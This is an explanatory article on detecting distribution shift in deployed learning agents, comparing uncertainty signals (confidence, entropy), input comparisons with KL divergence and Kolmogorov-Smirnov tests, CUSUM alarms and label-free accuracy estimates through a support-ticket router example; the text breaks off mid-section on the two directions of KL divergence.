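# Detecting distribution shift in deployed learning agents with entropy, confidence and KL divergence

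## What a monitor compares, and what can change

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions using a model fitted to data. The data come from some process, such as the customers of one company or the roads of one city, and the agent's record of success applies only to inputs from a similar process. Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the one producing the agent's current inputs. To detect it, an operator compares current inputs or outputs with a record of past ones, called the reference distribution. Most of the methods were first developed for classifiers, programs that assign each input to a class. Agents are harder to monitor because they act on their surroundings and some keep learning while deployed.

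### Why operators need substitutes for accuracy and reward

Performance is the natural thing to monitor. For a classifier this is accuracy, and for a reinforcement-learning agent it is reward, the numerical score the agent learns to increase. Developers can measure both before release, but Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. They give tracking drift, meaning shift that develops during deployment, as one reason to keep measuring after release. By then, however, the correct answers often come late or never.

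Compilers and test suites check coding agents' work quickly. Most other agents have no fast automatic check, according to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 20 case studies and surveys of 86 deployed systems. An AI insurance agent's mistakes, for example, show up only as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Of the practitioners who described their evaluation methods, 74% rely on human checking. This becomes harder as the number of users grows, a problem Rao and colleagues list as a separate barrier. Human scores can also be misleading. In the deployment that *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes, changes in who did the reviewing hid a real improvement in the agent, and performance also changed at times when the release log recorded no changes.

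Sometimes the correct answer does not exist yet when the model makes a prediction. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, work with a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, so nobody can score a prediction the day it is made. In other cases the feedback stops while the task continues. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves. The agent receives no more rewards, although the supervisor would still reward the same actions if present.

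Even where errors do show up, waiting for them may defeat the purpose. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that sets an upper bound on radio interference so that urgent messages get through at the first attempt. Lost messages are very rare by design, and a monitor built on them would need the failures that the system exists to prevent. In simulations of a predictor that was fitted once and never updated, interference stayed under the bound 96.5% of the time in stable conditions, but only 59% to 75% of the time under drift, and less than half the time when the scale of the interference changed. The predictor's outputs remained plausible throughout, so nothing would have revealed the decline without a monitor.

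### The agent's loop

Suppose a company's agent reads each incoming support ticket and routes it to the queue for billing, technical faults or account access. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one step of any agent's work with five quantities. For the ticket router, the state s is the customer's actual problem. The agent receives an observation o of that state, which is the text of the ticket, and selects an action a, which is one of the queues. The world then moves to a next state s′, in which the ticket is waiting in that queue, and the next step starts from there. The fifth quantity is the reward r, perhaps one point if staff close the ticket without passing it to another queue. The reward may take days to arrive, and it may never arrive if the customer gives up.

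### What can change

The older vocabulary of shift comes from classifiers and leaves the loop out. It has only an input x and a correct answer y, and it starts from their joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each pair. That distribution factorises in two ways, where the bar means "given":

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a photo app trained on summer pictures starts to receive winter ones, in which the backgrounds are white but the correct label for a dog is still "dog". Under class-prior shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. In flu season, a larger share of a clinic's patients have flu, but the illness causes the same symptoms as before. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. If a shop cuts its returns period from 60 days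 to 30, staff must now refuse a request on day 45 that they used to approve. The requests may look exactly as before, which is why a label-free monitor, one without access to correct answers or rewards, cannot detect pure concept drift.

An agent has more parts that can change. Wibowo and colleagues factorise the whole step:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

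A separate mechanism produces each factor. The first, p(s), is a separate mechanism only at the start of an episode, because every later state results from the previous step. To show the five kinds of change, the researchers built a Gridworld, a simulated 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. They trained the agents for 250 episodes, altered a single mechanism, and let the agents keep learning for 150 more. The table pairs each alteration with a change of the same kind that the ticket router could encounter.

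| What changes | In the Gridworld | For the ticket router |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | The agent starts on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom | A new product brings customers with new kinds of problem |
| Observation mechanism | The agent's local view slides by one cell along both axes | The web form starts to cut messages off after 500 characters |
| Policy implementation | The program rounds the agent's action scores to fixed steps | The operator runs the same model at lower numerical precision |
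| Transition dynamics | Obstacles that stood still now move one cell at every step | The technical team starts to send unclear tickets back to the router |
| Reward mechanism | A collision costs 1 point instead of 10, the target earns 1 instead of 10, and each move costs 0.1 instead of 0.0001 | The company starts to score the speed of the reply instead of whether the first queue solved the problem |

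All five changes lowered the average success rate of the experiment's three standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) compared with runs that had no shift. The size of the drop depended on the algorithm. DQN recovered best from the moving obstacles, but for PPO they were the most harmful of the five changes. So we can't tell how much a shift will harm a particular agent from the size of the environmental change alone.

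The two vocabularies overlap only partly. New initial states are covariate shift if the right queue for each text stays the same. A new reward mechanism is concept drift if it changes the best action. A change in the observation mechanism can be both, because shortened messages look unfamiliar and a text that used to indicate one problem may now come from another. A change in policy implementation has no counterpart in the older scheme, because P(x, y) describes the classifier's inputs and their correct answers, not the classifier itself.

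Wibowo and colleagues count a change as a shift only if at least one mechanism has changed. Obstacles that move by a fixed rule from the outset produce different states at every step, but there is no shift unless the rule itself changes. The agent's own learning updates don't count either, even if they lead it to parts of the grid it had never visited. The definition is clear but hard for an operator to apply, because the operator has the data and has to guess at the mechanism. The researchers leave open how to infer the changed mechanism from data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly says that, for classifiers and other predictive models, drift in the input features is not enough to identify its source.

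### Confidence, entropy and KL divergence

For every ticket the router's model assigns a probability to each of the three queues. Confidence is the largest of them, max pᵢ. Entropy measures how spread out they are:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a customer writes "you charged me twice in March", the model might assign a probability of 0.94 to billing and 0.03 to each of the other two queues. Confidence is then 0.94 and entropy is about 0.27 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Another customer writes "I can't open my invoice", which might belong in any of the queues, and the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Confidence falls to 0.40 and entropy rises to about 1.08 nats, close to the maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10, when all three queues are equally likely. Because these are probabilities over actions, their entropy is also the router's policy entropy.

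Neither number depends on the correct answer, and a router can send a ticket to the wrong queue with a confidence of 0.94. Calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, links the numbers to error. A calibrated router is right about 94% of the time when its confidence is 0.94. A router calibrated on old tickets may not be calibrated on new ones, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) observes that monitors with no labels have to assume something about calibration before they can guarantee a limit on false alarms.

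KL divergence compares two distributions. It is the average, under the first one, of the logarithm of the ratio between them:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are equal. For example, if the router sent 50% of tickets to billing, 30% to technical faults and 20% to account access in the reference period, and the shares this week are 30%, 30% and 40%, the divergence of this week from the reference is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.124 nats. In the other direction it is about 0.117, so a report of "the KL divergence" is incomplete unless it states the direction. The population stability index (PSI) adds the two directions together, so it is the same in either order. The same formula works for inputs, such as the share of tickets in each language or length range.

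### One strange ticket, or a strange week

Entropy can be computed for a single ticket, but shares and frequencies can be computed only for a collection. Novelty and drift differ in the same way. An input is novel if it is unlike anything in the reference data, such as the first ticket to arrive in Portuguese. Drift is a change across a window of many inputs. If account-access tickets double one week, that week's tickets have drifted, even if none of them is novel.

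In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) treat judging single inputs and detecting a change in the population as separate problems. Their detector takes the most recent k inputs to an image classifier and decides whether the group came from a different distribution. For comparison, they also computed confidence and entropy, which researchers normally use to judge inputs one at a time, for every image in the window and tested whether the averages differed from those on reference images. They found that these single-input methods can miss a change in the population.

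Window length also matters. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) compared windows of images with a fixed reference window of 1,000, varying the window size and the share of novel images in each window, from none to all. The test statistic varied less as the windows grew, which makes a small change easier to tell from chance. But a longer window takes longer to fill, and it mixes the first shifted inputs with more of the older, normal ones.

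### How to judge a detector

Researchers often summarise a detector that scores single cases by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shifted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC covers every possible alarm threshold, so it is useful for comparing methods but rather uninformative about how a detector will perform in use. An operator has to pick one threshold and accept its false-alarm rate, the share of normal cases that set off the alarm. Even a detector with an excellent AUROC can have a false-alarm rate of 1%, which means 100 needless alarms a day if there are 10,000 normal tickets.

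For a monitor that runs continuously, time is the better unit. The two quantities of interest are the average time between false alarms when nothing has changed, and the detection delay, the time from a real change to its alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard way to trade one against the other. Let z_t be today's average entropy across all tickets, in standard deviations above its usual level. The monitor keeps a running sum

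S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + z_t - k)

and raises an alarm when S_t goes above a threshold h. On normal days z_t averages zero, so the allowance k pulls the sum back down. The maximum with zero stops a long quiet spell from building up a deficit that a later change would first have to make good. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies the method to networks of interacting agents, also resets the sum to zero after each alarm. The formula responds only to rises; an operator who cares about falls as well runs a second sum with the sign of z_t reversed.

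If k = 0.5 and h = 5, and drift lifts z_t to exactly 1 every day, the sum grows by 0.5 a day and passes 5 on the eleventh day, even though no single day looks remarkable. Raising h to 10 delays the alarm to the twenty-first day but makes false alarms much rarer. Mahmood and colleagues cite a classical result, Lorden's bound, by which the average time between false alarms grows at least roughly as e^h, while the delay grows only in proportion to h. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, the bound applies to this example and gives an average of at least 148 days between false alarms at h = 5 and about 22,000 at h = 10. Real daily values seldom meet those conditions, so the figures are best used as a rough guide to how delay and false alarms change with h.

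The highest threshold is not necessarily the best. *KAISEN* (2026), which monitors the fairness of clinical risk models across groups of patients, tried CUSUM thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations in 48 simulated runs, and none of them detected the drift every time. The average delay made the higher thresholds look better than they were, because it excluded runs with no detection. In one group of patients the highest threshold gave no false alarms, but the paper warns against choosing it for that reason alone, because a worsening model would keep scoring patients until the drift was detected.

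What counts as a false alarm depends on the monitor's purpose. If the monitor is meant to detect any shift, an alarm is false only when nothing has changed, but if it is meant to protect performance, an alarm about a real but harmless shift is also false. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that methods based on error rates measure lost performance directly but need correct answers, while methods that compare data distributions don't need them but may flag harmless shifts.

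### Three views

When labels or rewards are not promptly available, researchers and operators disagree about what to monitor instead. Some favor tracking the agent's own uncertainty through confidence or entropy, reasoning that an agent tends to be less sure what to do in unfamiliar situations. Others favor comparing recent inputs with the reference distribution, using KL divergence or a similar measure, because this can reveal a change in the inputs even while the agent remains confident. A third group favors testing whether performance has fallen, using a few true labels or an indirect estimate of error, because only some shifts do harm.

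## The case for watching the agent's own uncertainty

The main attraction of monitoring uncertainty is that a trained model responds mostly to the features that matter for its task, so its outputs should change only when something relevant has changed. Suppose the ticket router's web form starts adding a legal notice to the end of every message. The notice makes each ticket longer and introduces new words, so a monitor that compares inputs would raise an alarm. But if the router gives those words no weight, its probabilities stay the same and the tickets go to the same queues as before.

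*Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (Baier, Schlör et al., 2021) makes this argument for neural networks in general. One of its examples is a factory where a model replaces manual quality control. If the readings change on a sensor that doesn't affect the model's predictions, a test on the inputs raises an alarm, and the factory pays experts to label new data for unnecessary retraining. DataEval's *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, a guide to a software library for checking machine-learning data, gives changes in background pixels and lighting as similar examples for image classifiers.

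Uncertainty is also easy to record. The router already computes its three probabilities to choose a queue, so the operator only needs to save them. They are available before the ticket moves, so a person can handle a ticket the router is unsure about. A statistic about the whole week's tickets comes too late for that.

The last part of the argument is that a model should become less certain on inputs its training didn't cover. For example, a simple router might add up a learned score for every word it knows. A ticket in Portuguese contains almost none of those words, so the router's prediction stays close to the usual shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Its confidence is then about 0.5, far below the 0.94 for a clear billing question. Large neural networks are less transparent, and some stay confident far from their training data, but the hope is that they behave roughly the same way.

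### Signals that can disagree

Confidence and entropy are two of the usual signals. Another is the margin, the difference between the two largest probabilities. These can rank the same tickets differently. Suppose the router outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) for one ticket and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for another:

| Output | Confidence | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |

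The ticket with the even split is more doubtful by confidence and margin. It is less doubtful by entropy, because its output gives one queue zero probability, while the other ticket's output gives every queue some probability. If the router is calibrated, confidence is the better guide to mistakes, since the chance of a wrong queue is 50% for the even split and 40% for the other ticket. With only two queues, all three signals put tickets in the same order.

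In practice the choice often matters little. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, mainly used confidence, but they also tried the KL divergence between a model's output p and the uniform distribution u, which gives all K classes the same probability. This is entropy in another form:

KL(p ‖ u) = ln K − H(p)

Its detection scores were highly correlated with those of confidence.

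A neural network's raw scores can be more informative than the probabilities computed from them. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so raw scores of (6, 6, 2) and (1, 1, −3) produce identical probabilities, even though the evidence for the two leading queues is much stronger in the first case. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) found that the largest raw score was better than confidence at detecting unfamiliar images on ImageNet and Places365, two large image collections. Confidence is especially weak when many classes overlap, because the network can then split the probability for an ordinary image among several similar labels.

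An agent's policy entropy, the entropy of its action probabilities, varies from state to state. A Gridworld agent next to its target will usually put nearly all its probability on one move, so its policy entropy is close to zero. But if two routes around an obstacle are equally short, a well-trained agent may split its probability equally between them. Its policy entropy is then ln 2, or about 0.69, although both moves are right. Some training algorithms also reward high policy entropy to keep the agent exploring. A single value therefore means little by itself, and an operator has to compare it with the same agent's past values in similar states. DQN, one of the algorithms in the Gridworld experiment, estimates the value of each action and normally takes the best one, so it has no action probabilities unless the operator converts these estimates into probabilities. Researchers have used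 the video game CoinRun to test whether policy entropy rises in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Two reasons for doubt

A single entropy value mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, as with the ticket "I can't open my invoice", which is ambiguous no matter how many tickets the router was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. A ticket in Portuguese may be clear, but the router is uncertain because it was trained on nothing similar. A monitor for distribution shift is mainly meant to detect epistemic uncertainty.

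An operator can separate them by running several versions of the model on the same ticket. If two versions both output (0.5, 0.5, 0), their predictions match, and both treat the ticket as ambiguous. If one outputs (1, 0, 0) and the other (0, 1, 0), the average is still (0.5, 0.5, 0), but all the uncertainty comes from their disagreement. In general, the entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the separate predictions plus a term for their disagreement.

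The versions can be an ensemble of several networks trained from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute. It runs one network many times and switches off a random selection of its neurons on each run. It also works for numerical outputs, such as a steering angle, because the variance of the answers can replace entropy. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) applies Monte Carlo dropout to self-driving systems and notes that it requires access to the network's internal structure. An operator who uses a model through another company's interface usually doesn't have that access.

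The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters for agents that keep learning. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for measuring uncertainty, tracked a model that updated itself after every new case. When the inputs changed abruptly, epistemic uncertainty rose briefly, then fell as the model learned about the new region. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed high because the labels there were noisier, and this kept total uncertainty high. An alarm based on total entropy would therefore have kept sounding after the model had learned what it could.

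### From a signal to an alarm

The simplest alarm checks each input separately. The operator collects a reference set of, say, 1,000 normal tickets and finds the fifth percentile of the agent's confidence on them. If this is 0.52, the monitor flags every new ticket with a confidence of 0.52 or less. *Igeood* (2022) gives a fixed confidence threshold of this kind as the natural baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The alarm will also flag about 5% of normal tickets, so it suits a response that takes little effort, such as asking a person to check.

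The reference tickets should not come from the training data. Models are usually more confident on examples they learned from, as DataEval points out, so a threshold chosen on those examples would be too high and would flag too many normal tickets.

The monitor can detect drift by counting how many tickets fall below the same threshold. In a normal window of 500 tickets, about 25 do. A count of 60 would be about seven standard deviations higher, assuming the tickets are independent.

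Another option is to compare averages. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, compute

ΔH = mean entropy of the current window − mean entropy of the reference window

Suppose entropy on normal tickets averages 0.45 nats with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the last 400 tickets average 0.50. ΔH is then 0.05, far too small to notice on a single ticket. But the average of 400 independent tickets has a standard error of 0.30/√400, or 0.015, so the rise is more than three times what chance alone would typically produce. Lamaakal and colleagues treat ΔH as one piece of evidence among several, and check a small number of true labels before deciding whether the system is safe to keep running.

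With a fixed window, the operator must guess how fast drift will develop. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) instead keeps a growing list of recent values and, after each new one, checks whether the list can be split into an older and a newer part whose averages clearly differ. If it can, ADWIN reports drift and discards the older part.

Averages can also hide a change. If half of the tickets become easier and half become harder, mean confidence may not move at all. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distribution instead. For each confidence level c, it computes the share of reference tickets at or below c and the share of current tickets at or below c. The test statistic D is the largest gap between these two shares:

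D = max |F_ref(c) − F_now(c)|

If 20% of reference tickets and 35% of current tickets have a confidence of 0.7 or less, the gap at that level is 0.15. With n reference tickets and m current ones, the limit for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 1.36 √((n + m)/(nm)). For 1,000 reference tickets and 200 current ones, the limit is about 0.105, so a gap of 0.15 raises an alarm. With only 50 current tickets, the limit is about 0.197, so the same gap does not raise one. An operator who runs the test daily at this setting should expect a false alarm about once every 20 days.

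The test also responds when confidence rises. For example, a faulty form that submits the same template text for every customer could make all tickets look like easy billing questions. A monitor that checks only for higher entropy would miss the fault.

DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* demonstrates a complete drift alarm. The model detects everyday objects in photographs, and the test data are 200 aerial pictures taken by drones over open water. The monitor computes the entropy of each detection and measures how far the distribution of entropies has moved, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. The baseline is the distance between two sets of ordinary photographs. A third ordinary set measured 0.20 times this baseline, and the drone pictures measured 3.43 times. The example illustrates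 the procedure well, but the shift from everyday photographs to aerial views of the sea is unusually easy to detect.

### From confidence to an estimate of accuracy

Several methods try to use confidence alone to estimate how many tickets are going to the wrong queue, a number that an alarm does not provide. In the example below, staff have checked the ten reference tickets but not the ten current ones. The router got seven of the reference tickets right, and its three mistakes had confidences of 0.86, 0.66 and 0.42.

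| Tickets | Confidence of each | Mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.55, 0.42 | 0.78 | 70% |
| Current | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.83, 0.77, 0.71, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.39 | 0.71 | unknown |

The most direct estimate of accuracy is average confidence. If the router were calibrated, a mean of 0.71 would imply 71% accuracy. But on the reference tickets its mean confidence was 0.78 and its accuracy was only 70%, so 71% is probably too high. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that shift tends to make this overestimate worse, because detectors often become overconfident on data unlike their training data. A widely used open-source method for estimating performance without labels also depends on calibration. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed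 Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), it typically overestimates performance when the correct answers change.

Difference of confidences uses only the change in the mean. In its simplest form, the estimate is

current accuracy ≈ reference accuracy − (reference mean confidence − current mean confidence)

For the router this gives 70% − (78% − 71%), or 63%. Constant overconfidence cancels out because it is in both means. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), which introduced the method, found that average confidence overestimated accuracy, but that the difference in average confidence was a useful guide to changes in accuracy under both artificial and natural shifts.

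Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence. The operator chooses a threshold t so that the share of reference tickets with confidence below t equals the error rate on those tickets. The router got three of the ten reference tickets wrong, so t must lie between the third- and fourth-lowest confidences, for example at 0.70. The estimated error rate on current tickets is the share with confidence below t. Four of the ten current tickets are below 0.70, so the estimated error rate is 40% and the estimated accuracy is 60%.

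The method requires only that the number of tickets below the threshold match the number the router got wrong, and it assumes the two totals will still match after the shift. The individual tickets can differ. In the reference set, the ticket at 0.55 was correct and the one at 0.86 was a mistake. With only ten tickets, moving one across the threshold would change the estimate by ten percentage points, so a real monitor needs many more.

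Garg and colleagues tested the method with both confidence and negative entropy as the score. The shifts included corrupted images, newly collected versions of old test sets and subgroups missing from the training data. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift without further assumptions.

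A more recent comparison, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), gives less reason to trust the estimates. In one group of natural shifts, difference of confidences missed the true accuracy by an average of 52.3 percentage points with confidence and 42.4 with entropy. Average thresholded confidence missed by 35.6 points with either. Errors were much smaller elsewhere, and calculating the estimate separately for each class helped. In one group of tests, this reduced the average error of difference of confidences from 10.3 to 4.0 points with confidence and from 8.5 to 3.8 with entropy. An operator could do the same for each queue if the reference set contains enough tickets from all of them.

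### What the experiments found

The modern case for this view began with Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments on image, text and speech models that are small by today's standards. They gave each classifier a mix of normal test cases and cases from a different source, and measured how well its confidence separated the two. The AUROC was 0.95 both for a classifier of ten kinds of object tested against photographs of scenes and for a film-review classifier tested against reviews of other products. Confidence also helped identify ordinary mistakes on the same ten kinds of object, with an AUROC of 0.93.

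Detection was weaker when unfamiliar cases resembled familiar ones. When the researchers trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup topics and tested it on five others, the AUROC fell to 0.75. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, reached 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. Slow drift may be hard to detect for the same reason.

One of their findings explains why alarms compare confidence with a reference distribution instead of relying on its raw value. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so confidence still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the work with showing that a detector does not necessarily need a model of the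 inputs, and describes the method as a baseline that was still hard to beat five years later.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) looked for shift in windows of inputs rather than single inputs. They altered sets of digits and small photographs with changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing examples of one class, then compared ways of detecting the change from between 10 and 10,000 images. The best method overall applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each of the classifier's ten output probabilities, with a stricter threshold than a single test would need, to limit false alarms. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected.

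| What the test compared | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All output probabilities | 47% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 26% | 41% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted classes only | 12% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

The advantage over raw pixels is largest in small windows, which matters most to an operator who wants an early warning. The poor results for predicted classes show how much information an operator loses by logging only the agent's chosen action. But the test on output probabilities detected slight noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images, and detected the removal of examples from one class only 7% of the time with 200 images.

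This test compares the probability of every class, not only the largest, so it measures more than uncertainty. If billing tickets replaced account-access tickets at the same confidence, a test on all three probabilities would detect the change, but a test on confidence alone would not. The outputs can also change when the shift does no harm. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects seen from one range of angles and ran it on objects seen from the opposite range. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

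Baier and colleagues tested more directly whether monitoring uncertainty avoids false alarms on harmless changes. They used Monte Carlo dropout to measure the uncertainty of each prediction and fed the values to ADWIN. Two artificial data streams contained both harmful drifts and input changes that did not affect the correct answers. The uncertainty monitor and a monitor that ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each input feature both found every harmful drift. The uncertainty monitor raised no false alarms, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor raised 17 on the first stream and 11 on the second. However, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor detected drifts sooner, after an average of 66 cases against 133 on the first stream and 50 against 247 on the second. An operator who has to pay for labels after each alarm may accept the uncertainty monitor's longer delay, but it would be harder to accept if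 every case handled before the alarm could injure someone.

The researchers used ten real datasets in which the exact timing of drift is unknown, so they judged each monitor by how well the model predicted after the retrainings its alarms triggered. They gave every method the same number of retrainings. On electricity price data, the uncertainty monitor's 13 retrainings produced a score of 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The input test scored 0.25 and evenly spaced retraining scored 0.36. Among these methods, the uncertainty monitor was best or joint best on all ten datasets. But with no limit on retraining, the input test reached 0.51 on the electricity data, using 269 retrainings.

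*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether more elaborate measures of uncertainty justify their extra computation. It compares five measures on seven data streams, again with ADWIN and retraining. Plain entropy from an unmodified network did about as well as the others. On one stream of insect recordings it had the best score, 0.519, against 0.503 for an ensemble of three networks. The unmodified network's runs took 6,821 seconds in total, and the ensemble's took 15,653. One method was much better calibrated than the rest but not clearly better at detecting drift.

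Their results also weaken one of Baier and colleagues' conclusions. With the best-calibrated method, retraining after alarms beat the same number of evenly spaced retrainings on three of seven streams, did worse on two, and made little difference on the other two. So for some kinds of drift, retraining on a fixed schedule works as well as retraining after alarms, or better.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, give a reason to expect early warnings. Suppose the router's probability for the correct queue drops from 0.9 to 0.6 on many tickets. It still routes them correctly, so its error rate has not changed, but it is closer to making mistakes. Their index, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct answer, rises from 0.1 to 0.4 on these tickets. They sort the index values into a histogram that puts all mistakes in a single bin,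 then test whether the histogram has changed. Any change in the error rate therefore changes the histogram, which can also change while the error rate stays the same.

Their detector led to the highest accuracy in 17 of 24 combinations of dataset and continuously learning classifier when compared with seven standard detectors. The comparison measured accuracy after the model had adapted, not how early each detector raised the alarm. The index also needs the correct labels. Replacing the correct label's probability with the largest probability would remove that requirement, but also the guarantee. If the router sends a ticket to the wrong queue with a confidence of 0.97 and gives the right queue a probability of 0.02, the index is 0.98, but 1 minus the largest probability is only 0.03.

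How well an uncertainty signal works also depends on the type of model. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026) tested disagreement among ensemble members as a drift signal on 12 artificial data streams, and compared it with six detectors based on errors and five based on input data. The signal worked well in ensembles of small neural networks. In ensembles of decision trees that update as data arrive, it did poorly on nearly every stream, with long delays and, in several settings, many false alarms.

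### The assumption behind all of these methods

All the label-free methods above assume that uncertainty rises with error. Baier and colleagues checked this by sorting the cases in each dataset into ten groups by uncertainty. In the seven classification datasets they could divide this way, predictions were most accurate in the group with the lowest entropy and least accurate in the group with the highest entropy.

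This is good evidence that entropy can pick out the riskier cases in a stream, but a drift alarm also needs each level of confidence to mean roughly the same chance of error after the shift as before. Suppose the router used to be right on 90% of the tickets to which it gave a confidence of 0.9 and is now right on 60%, while its accuracy at a confidence of 0.5 has fallen from 50% to 30%. A person who checks the low-confidence tickets will still find the most mistakes per ticket. But if the router assigns the same confidences as before, the mean entropy, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the accuracy estimates all stay the same, so the drop in accuracy doesn't trigger the alarm.

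## The case for comparing new inputs with past inputs

An input monitor doesn't use the agent's outputs, so it can detect a shift even when the agent is confident and wrong. Suppose the company starts selling wireless speakers, and customers write "it won't charge". The router has learned to associate "charge" with billing, so it sends these tickets to the billing queue with a confidence of 0.94, and mean entropy does not rise. But "speaker" and "battery", which almost never occur in the reference tickets, now appear in 6% of messages, and a monitor that counts words would detect the increase.

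Input monitoring can also give a warning before the agent makes any mistakes. If the web form cuts messages off after 500 characters and the longest messages grow from 300 to 450 over two months, the router still receives complete tickets, and the operator has time to change the form. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks monitor inputs for a similar reason when they use credit scorecards, which are models that estimate how likely a customer is to default on a loan. If a bank accepts 100 customers with an average default risk of 5%, it has to wait 12 months to see whether about five of them default. Until then, it can check whether customers' incomes and other attributes are distributed as they were when it built the model.

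The monitor can keep separate statistics for message length, language and product, so an alarm can show which feature changed, whereas a rise in entropy cannot. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) notes that one-feature tests are often used to find the source of a shift. Its examples include a monitor for chest X-ray models that tests scan metadata, image features and model outputs. The operator can also keep using the same reference inputs after replacing the model, and comparing inputs works for agents such as DQN that have no action probabilities.

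In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran an input monitor alongside a reinforcement-learning agent in a test bed for automated valet parking. The agent receives statistics on the processor and memory use of seven software services and chooses a fault detector for each. The monitor compares these statistics with earlier ones in three ways: a running sum similar to CUSUM, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each feature, and a count of inputs unusually far from the reference average. It raises an alarm only when all three detect a shift.

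After a real software update, the agent's F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, fell from 0.69 to 0.52. The monitor raised its alarm about ten minutes after the update, without using any labels. This is encouraging, but one update isn't enough to tell how often the monitor would raise a false alarm. On the service the researchers give figures for, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic was already 0.148 before the update, just under the limit of 0.15.

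When an alarm shows that inputs have changed, someone still has to find out why. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for marketing purposes, every customer gains an enquiry, although nobody has become a riskier borrower. The statistics banks use can't distinguish this from a real change in the customers.

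### The two directions of KL divergence

Suppose customers choose a topic from a menu before they write their message. In the reference period, 50% chose billing, 30% technical faults and 20% account access. This month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The two KL divergences are

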